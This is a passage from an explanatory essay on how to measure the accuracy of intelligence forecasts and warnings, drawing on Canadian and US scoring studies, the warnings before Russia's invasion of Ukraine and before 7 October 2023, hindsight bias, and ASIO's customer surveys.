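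David Mandel is a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, and Alan Barnes was a manager at the secretariat. By Mandel's account in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, Barnes was already tracking how his analysts' forecasts turned out when the two met. The analysts had also been putting a number from 0 to 10 beside most of their unconditional forecasts in the internal versions of their reports, which was very unusual. "Very unlikely", for example, might carry a 1. They left out forecasts worded too imprecisely to translate into a number. The numbers reminded them what their words were supposed to mean, and the analysts removed them before the reports went to customers.

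Only some of what the analysts wrote ended up in the main results.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| All judgements in the reports | 3,881 |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a number attached | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Forecasts left after removing team efforts and incomplete records | 1,514 |

Two subject experts from outside the division judged what had happened. Each coded a separate set of forecasts, but both coded the same 50 as a check and agreed on 90 per cent of them. Other experts rated each forecast's difficulty, importance and time frame, and Barnes reviewed their ratings, so these were less independent than the judgements of outcomes.

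The Canadian analysts' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.074, where lower is better. Someone who gave the overall rate of occurrence every time would have scored 0.240. Calibration error was 0.016 and discrimination was 0.182, which means the forecasts accounted for about 76 per cent of the variation in outcomes. The best forecasters in Tetlock's earlier study of political experts accounted for about 20 per cent. The Canadian analysts put 94 per cent of events on the correct side of 50 per cent. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right about 60 per cent of the time.

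Mandel and Barnes also measured discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen one that did not. Guesswork scores 0.5, and the maximum is 1. The analysts scored 0.940 overall. Senior analysts (0.951) scored higher than junior ones (0.909), and forecasts that the experts rated easier (0.966) scored higher than harder ones (0.913).

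Excluding forecasts could have made the analysts look better than they were, since vague forecasts may be the ones about which analysts know least. To test this, Mandel and Barnes gave partial outcomes to the ambiguous cases, which raised the Brier score to 0.090. Treating forecasts without numbers as 50 per cent guesses instead raised it to 0.097. Both are still good scores. A public dataset, also called *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2026), lists the probability, outcome and Brier score for each of the 1,514 forecasts, so readers can check the arithmetic.

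The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they considered probable happened more often than they forecast, and events they considered improbable happened less often. They were more underconfident on difficult forecasts and on those that mattered more to policy. Yet they seldom gave probabilities near the middle of the scale. Mandel and Barnes suspect that analysts habitually try to say something useful without overstating it, because they have to defend their judgements to managers and sceptical officials.

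Because of this caution, customers receive less information than the analysts have. Mandel and Barnes tried correcting for it afterwards by replacing each number with a more extreme one from the same scale. A 6 became a 7.5, a 7.5 became a 9 and a 9 became a 10. The typical calibration error fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They tested the correction on the same forecasts they had used to fit it, so it would probably do less well on new ones. Turning 9 into 10 also seems unwise even if it improves the average, because a customer who hears that something is certain may stop preparing for the alternative.

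### Were the questions easy?

Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers replied in *Judging political judgment* (2014). They accepted that the Canadians had done well but objected to the comparison with Tetlock's experts, who had forecast anonymously and often five years ahead or more. The Canadian analysts had to answer for their forecasts, 96 per cent of which covered less than a year. Over similar periods, the best teams in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US government had achieved Brier scores much like the Canadians'.

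Tetlock and Mellers compared the problem to forecasting the weather in Phoenix, where it hardly changes, and in St Louis, where it often does. More than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, meaning the analysts were nearly certain and right. The experts rated 55 per cent of the questions as "harder", but they did so after the events, when surprises tend to look more predictable than they were. They also had no outside questions for comparison, so "harder" meant harder than the rest of the Canadian list.

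Evaluators may never learn how difficult some questions were. If an analyst gives a fairly high chance of a deadly clash between Chinese and Japanese ships by a certain date, and two captains narrowly avoid one, the analyst scores poorly and someone who dismissed the danger scores well. Averaging over many forecasts reduces the effect of luck, but not if a whole period happened to be quiet.

Mandel and Barnes (2017) returned to the question in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, using 3,622 forecasts from strategic intelligence reports. This time they translated the analysts' words into numbers, which they could do for only 2,013 forecasts because the other 1,609 were worded too imprecisely. The usable forecasts again showed very good calibration and discrimination, and the analysts were again underconfident.

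To test whether easy questions explained the results, Mandel and Barnes looked separately at key judgements, the conclusions that a report presents as most important. These were as accurate as the rest. They did the same for forecasts with probabilities of at most 5 per cent or at least 95 per cent, reasoning that analysts are most certain about easy questions. These near-certain forecasts discriminated less well than the others and were no better calibrated. Even when they scored all the unusable forecasts as 50 per cent guesses, the whole set did much better than several guessing strategies.

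This answers part of the objection by showing that obvious predictions did not inflate the average. But the tests compare Canadian forecasts only with each other, so the whole list could still have been easier than Tetlock's. Certainty is also an imperfect sign that a question was easy, since people are sometimes certain about hard questions. To settle the matter, different groups would have to forecast the same events at the same time.

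The Canadian results are more useful as a record of one organisation than as a ranking against others. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed the whole programme after about a decade and reported high accuracy and significant underconfidence, whether or not the analysts had used numbers. The earlier scores had converted words of probability into numbers as the organisation intended, but customers interpret those words in their own ways. When Mandel and Irwin allowed for this, the forecasts lost a substantial amount of accuracy. An agency can therefore score well by its own definitions while the officials who read its reports get less accurate forecasts, so Mandel and Irwin recommend printing the numerical probabilities in reports.

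### Scoring reports that contain no numbers

Most agencies have no record of numerical forecasts like the Canadian one. Researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, developed a method for scoring the forecasts in ordinary reports. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) tried it on 14 public documents. Nine came from Stratfor, a private intelligence company, and three from the defence publisher Jane's. The other two were the declassified key judgements of US National Intelligence Estimates, one on Iraq and one on terrorism.

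The researchers extracted every unconditional forecast and kept its original wording, however vague. Several experienced readers then estimated the probability that the document conveyed for each forecast, setting aside their own beliefs, and the researchers averaged these estimates. Other people, who saw neither the document nor the probabilities, judged whether each event had happened, with the option of answering "not sure" or "don't know".

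The Iraq estimate, for example, said that outside countries were unlikely to be a major driver of violence in Iraq. Two readers took this to mean an 80 and an 85 per cent chance that they would not be, and a third gave no answer. One outcome rater judged that the forecast had proved false and the other could not tell, so it counted as a confident mistake on one person's judgement. For a forecast about Turkey eliminating a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq, the three readers gave 70, 30 and 50 per cent. The outcome raters contradicted each other, so the researchers left it out of the accuracy scores.

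The readers agreed reasonably well, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.70 for the three who read everything. Outcome raters agreed 79 per cent of the time when both gave an answer. The researchers could score 187 of 237 forecasts, and the stated probabilities differed from what happened by about 11 percentage points on average. Readers who already knew the outcomes did not give better scores than readers who worked in advance, so hindsight does not seem to have raised the scores.

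Discrimination looked poor, but Lehner and colleagues argue that this is weak evidence of the analysts' ability. Analysts leave obvious forecasts out of reports to save space, and they tend to describe what will probably happen. Most of the probabilities therefore fell between 70 and 90 per cent, which left little room to distinguish events that happened from those that didn't. The analysts may also have correctly dismissed dozens of other dangers that never appeared in the reports. To measure discrimination fairly, an evaluator has to give everyone the same questions.

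Stastny and Lehner did this with 41 classified reports, published between October 2012 and May 2014, which the US agencies regarded as high-quality work. They drew 99 questions from the reports and posted them on a prediction market that the agencies ran for their own staff on a classified network. Participants used points to buy and sell shares in possible outcomes, and the price of a share served as the forecast probability of that outcome. Thousands of people had joined, and several hundred took part regularly.

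Five experienced analysts who did not use the market read the reports and inferred the probability each one implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 30.2 percentage points from the outcome, and the inferred probabilities were 41.6 points away. Neither set was well calibrated. Of 24 events to which the reports seemed to give a 60 to 80 per cent chance, only eight happened.

The market had newer information than the reports, because questions usually went up at least a month after the report came out. But its advantage shrank when the delay was longer, whereas newer information should have made it grow. The advantage also remained when readers updated their inferences to allow for recent events. Stastny and Lehner concluded that the market was the better forecaster.

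Mandel (2019) disputed this in *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on their study. Each reader had given a personal forecast on the same question before opening a report. Mandel argued that nobody could then put that forecast aside and extract a different number from pages of prose. He recalculated the scores using the original data.

| Source of the probability | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
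| Reader's own forecast before reading | 0.194 |
| Reader's inference from the report | 0.252 |
| Reader's own forecast after reading | 0.150 |

Individual readers forecast about as accurately as the market without a crowd's help. After reading the reports, they were slightly more accurate than the market, although that difference could have been chance. Their own forecasts also correlated with their inferences at 0.52. Mandel concluded that the study had in effect compared the market with five other analysts.

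He may be overstating the contamination. A well-informed reader and a well-informed report would often agree even if the reader set their own opinions aside completely, so some correlation is to be expected. Stastny and Lehner had checked for the problem and found that readers' inferences leaned towards their own opinions 61 per cent of the time, when 50 per cent would have meant no influence. But on 22 of the 83 questions that at least two readers answered, their inferences differed by 50 percentage points or more. With so much disagreement, a score of 0.252 could reflect bad forecasts, unclear writing or poor guesses about what the writing meant.

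The table suggests that the reports were more useful than their own forecasts showed. In 37 cases, a reader moved away from a report's apparent conclusion after reading it, and in 32 of them the reader's forecast improved. The evidence in those reports seems to have been better than the judgements drawn from it, though 37 cases from five people is a small basis for a general rule.

Mandel proposed a cleaner trial in which analysts working in the usual way would answer the same questions as the market, some using the seven ICD 203 phrases and others using numbers. Nobody would have to guess what a report meant. The main obstacle is that agencies rarely let researchers run such tests.

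### Overconfident officials and cautious analysts

The Canadian analysts were too cautious, but people in the same line of work are often too confident. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, reports on his survey of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were attending four defence colleges and made 63,130 judgements.

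Most questions concerned facts the officials could have looked up, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true only 57 per cent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 per cent of them would have done better by answering 50 per cent to every question. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, which shows they knew something about the subjects, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge.

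Officials were also overconfident when they used words. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 per cent of the time. They were even more overconfident about future events than about current facts, although the questions may not have been equally hard. They also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement was true. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the average answers added up to 110 per cent, when they should have added up to 100.

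Before taking the survey, a randomly chosen group of officials spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants. They scored 0.274 on average, better than the 0.291 for the others, almost entirely because they were more cautious. That is still worse than they would have scored by answering 50 per cent every time. Each official took the survey only once, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

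Friedman measured people's quick instincts, whereas managers, and often colleagues, had reviewed the Canadian forecasts. Both results could be right. Review may remove overconfidence, or cautious people may become intelligence analysts, and neither study can separate these explanations. Friedman also cites Nicholas Miller's work on 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates. Miller found that the judgements were overconfident at first and improved over time.

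An agency therefore has to score its own forecasts to know whether its analysts should be more or less certain. Advice to be less certain would have helped almost all of Friedman's officials but made the Canadian analysts' forecasts worse.

### The objections to keeping score

Lehner and colleagues found that many analysts disliked the idea of measuring accuracy. Some called it impossible, and others thought it would be harmful. Friedman and Zeckhauser discussed several of the same objections.

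Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that evaluators can measure an analyst's judgement over a series of forecasts, even if each forecast answers a unique question. A poker player who misjudges the odds will sometimes win a hand, but the losses become obvious over an evening. Sceptics often object that a particular coup happens only once, so nobody can replay it a hundred times to see whether 60 per cent was the right probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that agencies need judgement because their questions are unique, since past results would supply the odds if the same question kept coming back.

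Vague wording is a more serious obstacle. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that an agency can learn a good deal without numbers by checking whether events it calls "very likely" happen more often than those it calls "likely". This check works only when analysts use such terms and describe an event that someone can recognise afterwards. In the larger Canadian study, 44 per cent of forecasts were too imprecise to translate into probabilities. An evaluator should publish that share beside the Brier score, because an agency could otherwise improve its record by being vague about anything difficult.

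The workload is easier to deal with. Abbot Smith, a CIA official, estimated in 1969 that scoring nearly twenty years of national estimates would mean going through at least 25,000 judgements. Friedman and Zeckhauser answered that four people could keep up by scoring one judgement a day each. Allowing for weekends and holidays, it would take about five, though one a day is a leisurely pace. A modern agency produces far more judgements, and the Canadian division alone wrote more than 500 a year, but an agency can score a random sample.

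Some analysts told Lehner and colleagues that a forecast can look wrong because officials acted on it and prevented the event. To test whether this effect is large enough to matter, the researchers suggest having independent raters mark which forecasts probably influenced events, without knowing the scores, and then comparing those forecasts' scores with the rest. The raters would still need to know what officials did with a report, and agencies often do not know that.

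Another worry is that scores would harm good analysts. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the present system already does, because managers may reward the number of reports an analyst writes, and one famous mistake can outweigh years of sound work. A long record of scores would protect an analyst who made one such mistake, but a short record might not. The Canadian study had about 100 scored forecasts per analyst over almost seven years, or roughly 15 a year. At that rate, one failed 90 per cent forecast adds 0.054 to an analyst's Brier score for the year, and the whole division averaged only 0.074. Yearly scores therefore make more sense for a division than for a person whose promotion depends on them.

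Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts enter their main forecasts in a database when they submit a report, with a probability and a date for each. When the date arrives, the database would prompt someone to record what happened. The agency could also note each question's importance and have an independent person rate its predictability in advance, which would avoid the hindsight problem in the Canadian difficulty ratings. The same records would show whether analysts had considered a surprising event before it happened.

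Mandel and Irwin wrote in 2021 that most intelligence organisations did not track the accuracy of their forecasts. Friedman wrote in 2025 that most national security bureaucracies did not systematically collect the data needed to find and correct their biases.

An agency that keeps no record of how its forecasts turned out has only the latest scandal to learn from. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, called the result "accountability ping-pong". Politicians want analysts to speak up sooner after an attack that nobody predicted, and to be more cautious after a threat turns out to be imaginary. An agency can satisfy either demand by raising or lowering all its probabilities, but a measure of discrimination would show that it had become no better at telling real threats from imaginary ones.

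## Judging warnings and false alarms

A good warning unit can raise more false alarms than correct ones. The crises it watches for are rare, and missing one usually does far more harm than a false alarm, so the unit should often warn even when a crisis is unlikely. If officials then act and prevent the crisis, the warning looks mistaken. Calibration and Brier scores handle these problems poorly, so warnings need a separate test.

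### Hits, misses and false alarms

A warning followed by the event is a hit, an event without a warning is a miss, and a warning without the event is a false alarm.

Suppose a unit watches 50 countries for 20 months, or 1,000 country-months, and ten of those country-months bring a crisis such as a coup or an invasion. The unit warns of eight of the crises. It also raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the 990 quiet country-months, or about 50 times. About 14 per cent of its roughly 58 warnings come true.

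The unit's warnings are informative even though six out of seven come to nothing. Only 1 per cent of all months bring a crisis, so a warning means that the danger is about fourteen times higher than usual. When the unit stays quiet, the chance of a crisis is about 1 in 470. A minister who judges the unit by its false alarms alone may conclude that it is useless. Counting the share of months it called correctly would be even more misleading, because a unit that never warned of anything would get 99 per cent right, compared with about 95 per cent for this one.

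Whether 50 false alarms are too many depends on what they cost. Leaving aside the effect of one warning on the next, a unit should warn when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

Here *p* is the probability of the crisis, *M* is the harm that a warning would avoid and *F* is the harm that a false alarm does. If *M* is 20 times *F*, the unit should warn of any crisis with more than about a 5 per cent chance. A unit that warns more readily might catch nine crises instead of eight but raise the alarm in 10 per cent of quiet months. Catching the extra crisis would add about 50 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a missed crisis does more than 50 times as much harm as a false alarm.

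Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024), in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*, point out that customers learn to ignore a unit that warns too readily, but a unit that waits for more certainty may leave them no time to act. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* presents a mathematical model in which the choice between warning now and waiting depends partly on how long the customer needs to respond.

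False alarms can also be ruinous. *Born to warn*, an essay from KCSI, a British centre for intelligence studies, gives the American warnings about Iraqi weapons as an example. The weapons did not exist, and the war that followed killed hundreds of thousands of people. Because a miss is not always worse than a false alarm, an evaluator should ask what customers were likely to do with the warning.

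### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Now suppose that officials act on the same unit's warnings and avert five of the eight crises it saw coming.

| | Nobody averts a crisis | Officials avert five |
|---|---|---|
| Crises that happen | 10 | 5 |
| Hits | 8 | 3 |
| Misses | 2 | 2 |
| Warnings with no crisis afterwards | about 50 | about 55 |
| Share of crises the unit warned of | 80% | 60% |
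| Share of warnings that come true | about 14% | about 5% |

The unit did its job equally well in both columns, but both of its scores were lower in the second, where its customers acted on its warnings. A unit that cared only about its scores would therefore want its customers to ignore it.

Grabo, a veteran American warning analyst, notes in the guide *Warning Intelligence* that people can rarely prove that a forecast averted a disaster. According to *Born to warn*, a successful warning can look like a false alarm, and the damage to its reputation may make an agency more reluctant to warn next time.

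The same uncertainty also gives agencies an excuse, because any false alarm could in principle be a disaster that somebody averted. Evaluators should therefore look for evidence that the enemy was preparing to act and that the response changed its plans. Such evidence sometimes turns up years later, in captured documents or interrogations of prisoners. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* reports that Israeli investigators learned during the Gaza war that Hamas had come close to launching its attack at least twice before October 2023, around the spring holidays of 2022 and 2023. If an analyst had warned of an attack in either spring, an evaluator would have recorded a false alarm, although the danger was real. Evaluators should be able to reopen old grades, and they should keep a third category for warnings that nobody can yet classify.

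### What an evaluator can check instead

The evaluator first has to decide what counts as a warning. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, found that American agencies have used the term inconsistently, over time and between organisations. If a worried email between two analysts counts, almost every attack was preceded by a warning. Grabo's stricter rule, quoted by Gustafson and colleagues, is that a warning does not exist until a policymaker has received it and knows he has been warned.

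With that settled, an evaluator can check five things without knowing whether the event would have happened anyway.

| Check | Question | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Did the customer have long enough to do something useful? | The date of the warning and the time a response takes |
| Clarity | Could a busy reader tell what might happen, where, roughly when and how likely it was? | The text as the agency sent it |
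| Recipient | Did it reach someone with the power to act? | Distribution lists, diaries, interviews |
| Evidence | Did the intelligence available that day support it? | The files as they stood, including contrary reports |
| Response | What did the customer do, and why? | Orders and minutes of meetings |

Agencies and their customers will disagree most about the response to a warning. Jones (2026), in *Out of the Shadows*, a US Army War College monograph on the Ukraine war, argues that warning intelligence helps only if it persuades someone to act. That is true from the government's point of view, but judging an agency by this standard would hold it responsible when a stubborn minister ignores its warning. An evaluator can avoid this by recording the response separately from the other four checks.

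The evaluator needs both the checks and the counts, because a unit could write clear, timely, well-supported warnings every week and still exhaust its customers with too many warnings. The evaluator should also apply the checks to a sample of false alarms and quiet periods, as well as to famous crises.

### The warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine

Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. By October 2021, about four months earlier, US officials had detailed intelligence on Russian plans and thought a major attack likely. Gustafson and colleagues judged the warnings by whether they were clear enough to prompt a response and early enough to allow one, and concluded that the American, British and Baltic warnings met both standards.

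The evidence was strong and of several kinds. Russian units that had gone to Belarus for an exercise stayed there with large stockpiles of ammunition. Satellite images showed that the supporting units an invasion would need had arrived. Medical supplies, including blood, moved towards the border.

The date of Russia's invasion of Ukraine was harder to predict than the invasion itself. Officials thought an invasion on 20 January 2022 was likely, and President Biden told allies that one could come on 16 February, but Russia did not invade on either date. An evaluator who scored each date as a separate warning would record two false alarms, while one who scored a warning of a large invasion in early 2022 would record a hit. The second approach is fairer, because commanders can order an attack at a few hours' notice once their troops are in position. But the warning needs an end date, because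 otherwise a unit could repeat it until an invasion happened.

Some of the CIA's reports could look like misses out of context. In December 2021 and again in January 2022, the agency reported that President Putin had not yet decided to invade Ukraine, according to The Intercept (2022). Officials later said he made the final decision just before the attack. If so, the reports were accurate, and they were compatible with a warning that he was preparing for war and might well choose it.

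The warnings convinced only some governments. French military intelligence had a clear picture of the build-up, its new head later said, but its analysts thought that conquering Ukraine would cost Russia too much and that Putin had other options. They judged the cost correctly but misjudged Putin, and changed their minds only the evening before the invasion. Ukraine's own government believed until the last hour that Russia was bluffing or would not dare. An evaluator who checked only whether Washington had warned its allies would miss how little some of them believed the warnings.

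The warning did lead to action in Washington, where Biden decided to share intelligence with allies and Ukraine and to publish some of it. Jones credits this with helping to unite NATO, but publication did not deter Russia, and he thinks disclosure has limited power to deter an adversary. If disclosure had persuaded Putin to send his troops home in January, the United States would have appeared to have invented the threat of war, two decades after its mistake about Iraqi weapons.

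The same agencies, the CIA and Britain's MI6, wrongly assumed that Russia would take over Ukraine quickly, according to a Taipei Times account (2026) based on more than 100 interviews. An evaluator should grade that forecast separately from the invasion warning, because it affects different decisions. A government that expects a country to fall within days has little reason to send it weapons that take weeks to arrive.

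These judgements come from scholars and journalists who relied mainly on public sources and interviews, often with officials who had reason to be proud of the warnings. The scholars and journalists did not have the classified reports or a list of other invasions the agencies had warned of. When The Washington Times (2022) asked whether the intelligence committees of Congress would review the agencies' performance, the committees' spokespeople did not respond.

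### Israel before 7 October 2023

Hamas fighters from Gaza killed nearly 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023 and took 251 hostage. Israel had held a version of the attack plan, which it called "Jericho Wall", since 2018. Several official inquiries have each examined a different question about the failure.

| Inquiry | Who ran it | What it examined |
|---|---|---|
| Military investigations, from March 2024 | The Israeli military | Major operational questions and dozens of separate battles |
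| Shin Bet inquiry, published March 2025 | Israel's domestic security agency | Why the agency did not detect and prevent the attack |
| Turgeman panel, from March 2025 | A retired general, for the military's chief of staff | The quality of the military's investigations, and the wider causes |
| Numa panel | A retired general, for the military's chief of staff | How the military handled the "Jericho Wall" plan |

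Israeli military investigators found a "fundamental misunderstanding" of Hamas that went back decades, according to Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). This finding describes the analysts' beliefs more than the warning system. The military did not publish the whole investigation.

A new chief of staff then set up the Turgeman panel to judge the quality of these investigations, according to The Media Line's *IDF Review Outlines Chain of Failures on October 7*. The panel graded them by colour, and All Israel News reports that it rated some inadequate, unprofessional or lacking usable recommendations. Israel National News reports that the panel also concluded that the military had enough good information to raise an alert if analysts had handled it professionally. This finding rules out a lack of information as an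 excuse for the failure to warn.

Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025) sets out the hour-by-hour timeline from a summary the Shin Bet published. At 1:00 a.m. the agency reported emergency preparations by Hamas but also signs of restraint, and judged that Hamas did not want to escalate. At 3:03 a.m. it told the security services and the Prime Minister's National Security Council that several Hamas brigades were activating networks of mobile phones, and that with other signs this "could point to Hamas offensive activity". At 4:30 a.m. the agency's chief briefed his deputies, and a force went south that was far too small for what followed.

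The 3:03 message would score poorly on clarity. "Could" fits almost any probability, and a reader would not have guessed that thousands of attackers were about to cross the border. The message's delivery is also in dispute. The Prime Minister's security staff received it, but Benjamin Netanyahu's office complained that the Shin Bet chief had not woken him. By Grabo's rule, Netanyahu was not warned that night, even though his government had received the message.

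The record over the preceding years was worse. Military intelligence obtained a detailed version of Hamas's attack plan, "Jericho Wall", in May 2022, sixteen months before the attack. According to Ynet, the military's Operations Directorate discussed it only twice that year and recommended no reinforcements. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, has said he learned of the plan only after the attack. Some senior officers who had read it did not know that Israel had found its core in 2018, so they could not see that Hamas had been developing it for years.

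In late September or early October 2023, a sergeant in military intelligence, known as V., wrote to senior intelligence officers that Hamas had trained for the plan and could carry it out when the order came. A lieutenant colonel had answered V.'s warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me." In *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a 2024 study for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, Hanauer and Connell write that many junior analysts and border sentries raised the alarm, and they put most of the blame on leaders who would not listen.

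Testimony to the Numa panel suggests a smaller number. Ynet reports that only two or three junior members of military intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. Both accounts may be right, since a sentry can report unusual training without knowing about the plan. For an evaluator, the number matters less than how far up the warnings went. V. made an accurate judgement in an internal email, but the agency failed to warn the government.

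None of these inquiries was asked to judge Israel's political leaders, and the Numa panel's mandate excludes them. The Shin Bet nevertheless criticised the policy of letting Qatari money into Gaza to buy calm, and *From security chiefs to Arab leaders* (Fox, 2026) lists warnings to Netanyahu from his own intelligence officials and from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. Netanyahu long opposed an independent state commission. On 25 November 2026 a new parliament voted 65 to 50 to give preliminary approval to a bill creating one (The Straits Times, *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry*, 2026). The bill needed three more readings. Without a report from such a commission, outsiders know much more about why officers ignored the evidence than about what ministers did with the warnings they received.

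### Can anyone eliminate surprise?

Richard Betts, an American political scientist, thinks governments will always suffer intelligence failures because evidence is ambiguous, people are ambivalent about what it means, and institutions let their reforms decay. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he blames the major failures mainly on the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them.

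Betts argues that reforms tend to create new problems. Analysts who always describe the worst case will catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms. An official devil's advocate can become a formality. Israel's military similarly set up "red teams" in the weeks before the Hamas attack to challenge its assumptions about Gaza. In late September, the teams largely agreed with the prevailing view that Hamas did not want to escalate.

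In *The Plots that Failed* (2011), Erik Dahl of the US Naval Postgraduate School examined unsuccessful terrorist plots against the United States. According to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, foiled attacks are better evidence of what works than successful ones, because hindsight can reveal missed opportunities to stop an attack but cannot show that taking them would have prevented it.

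Dahl told START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, that intelligence successes usually come from specific intelligence about a particular attack, and from leaders who trust their intelligence staff enough to listen. They rarely come from a brilliant analyst who connects scattered clues, he said. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, he rejects the usual explanation of surprise, which is that warnings get lost in irrelevant information or that analysts lack imagination.

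Betts and Dahl agree that leaders matter, but differ over whether studying past cases can do much to prevent surprises. Betts could be right that some surprises will always happen, even if Dahl's advice reduces their number, so an evaluator should not demand a record without any. But an agency should not cite Betts to excuse a particular failure before anyone has checked whether it was avoidable.

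The two cases partly support Dahl's argument. Washington had specific intelligence about Ukraine and a president who listened. Israel had its attacker's detailed plan but no date, and its leaders did not listen. But calling leaders "receptive" is a circular explanation if the only evidence is that they acted. An evaluator would need a measure from before they acted, such as how often they met their intelligence staff. Foiled plots are also a difficult sample, because some would have collapsed anyway. Dahl notes that groups that study prosecutions think the US government has exaggerated how many it foiled.

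### Limiting hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once we know what happened, to think it was easier to foresee than it was. Inquiries into disasters are especially prone to it because they work backwards from the attack. In the example of the 1,000 country-months, a reviewer who reads only the files on the ten crises finds eight warnings and wonders why anyone ignored them. That reviewer doesn't see the other 50 or so of the 58 warnings, which look much the same but led to nothing.

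To correct for this, reviewers can reconstruct what officials knew at each hour, including the evidence against the warning. The Shin Bet's timeline includes some of this information. Between 5 October and the early hours of the 7th, Hamas gradually activated 45 SIM cards, which now looks like an obvious signal. Agents dismissed it because a similar number had been activated at the same time the year before. One precedent is weak evidence, but it makes the mistake easier to understand. A reviewer should find out how often Hamas had activated that many cards and what followed each time.

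Reviewers can also look at what well-informed outsiders thought at the time. In *Caught off guard?*, Michaels did this for Germany, whose government seemed surprised by the invasion of Ukraine. To judge what German officials could reasonably have known, she studied how selected outside experts had warned about a Russian attack. The method is useful because experts can't rewrite what they have published. But it works only if the reviewer chooses the experts without regard to who was right, since somebody nearly always predicted the event. Outsiders also lack secret intelligence, so their failure to foresee an attack would not excuse an agency that had the plan in its files.

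In a stricter test, analysts who do not know the outcome would read old files, mixed with files from periods when nothing happened, and say which ones justify a warning. This would not work for 7 October, which every analyst would recognise, but it should work for obscure crises. It also requires agencies to keep the warnings that managers rejected, including the ones that were wrong. The public knows about V.'s email because the attack happened. To judge whether the lieutenant colonel was foolish to dismiss it, a reviewer would also need to see the emails officers like him received warning of attacks that never came.

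## Asking the officials who use the intelligence

Officials who use a report can tell an evaluator things that a grader can't learn from its text, such as whether it arrived before the meeting or the day after, and whether they had already heard the news from an ambassador. They are much less able to say whether the report was right. A survey of these officials therefore mainly measures the effect of reports, and only roughly, because it records what they remember and are willing to say.

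### Four ways to ask

An agency can attach a short rating form to each report, so that officials assess a specific document while they still remember it. But busy officials ignore forms, so replies tend to come from those whom the report delighted or annoyed, and an assistant may fill one in for a minister who never read the report. An annual survey takes less of officials' time and covers a whole year's work, but they answer it from a general impression, which the latest crisis may dominate.

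Interviewers can ask follow-up questions. Officials may also speak more frankly to an outside contractor than to the agency, since they have to go on working with the agency. Briefers, the officers who take reports to senior officials and discuss them in person, can see which page a minister stops at and bring back questions the same day. That makes their feedback quick and detailed, but ministers may be polite to a briefer, and a briefer has little reason to report that a minister was bored.

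The Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), which counters espionage and terrorism inside Australia, has published results from its own questionnaires and from a survey by an outsider with long experience of national security. The outsider's survey covered 64 of ASIO's government and industry customers in 2017. All of them regarded the agency as an "effective, capable and reliable partner", according to its annual report for that year (ASIO, 2017).

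The customers' praise was unanimous, but they also had specific complaints that managers could act on. Some had trouble getting reports that ASIO issued outside office hours. Some thought it put too little into countering espionage compared with terrorism. Others wanted preliminary assessments straight after an attack, and ASIO's threat assessment centre started a new line of reports to provide them. ASIO put the results for one activity, collecting foreign intelligence inside Australia, in a classified version of the annual report.

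### What to put in the questionnaire

Under ICD 203, graders judge whether a report is relevant to its customer, but an agency can ask the customer directly with a questionnaire. The questions should be about events the customer can recall, since "How satisfied are you?" mostly measures goodwill.

| Question | What the answer helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Did the report arrive before you had to decide? | Whether it could have made any difference |
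| What did it tell you that you did not already know? | Whether the agency added anything to the news and the embassies |
| Which decision did it affect, and how? | Whether there is a claim that someone can check |
| What would you have done without it? | How much of the decision to credit to the report |
| Did it contradict your own view or your department's? | Whether customers mark down unwelcome reports |
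| What did you need and not get? | Gaps that no rating of existing reports can reveal |

Each question should ask only one thing. In its 2023–24 questionnaire, ASIO asked customers to rate the impact of its advice from 1 to 9, but the scale combined several qualities. According to the annual report for that year (ASIO 2024), a LOW rating (1 to 3) meant that the advice gave little or no context and did not influence the customer's decisions. A MEDIUM rating (4 to 6) meant that it gave context, was relevant and practical, and influenced decisions. A HIGH rating (7 to 9) meant that it was timely, relevant, practical and focused, provided or enabled options, and directly shaped decisions.

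These definitions leave no correct answer for a customer who learned a great deal from a report but decided nothing differently, because LOW means little context and MEDIUM requires influence. The 1990 estimate on Yugoslavia falls into this gap, and it could not have earned a HIGH rating either, because it offered no options. ASIO also asked for examples of how its advice had helped and what would give it more impact, and those answers are probably more useful to its managers than the ratings.

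### Four years of scores from ASIO

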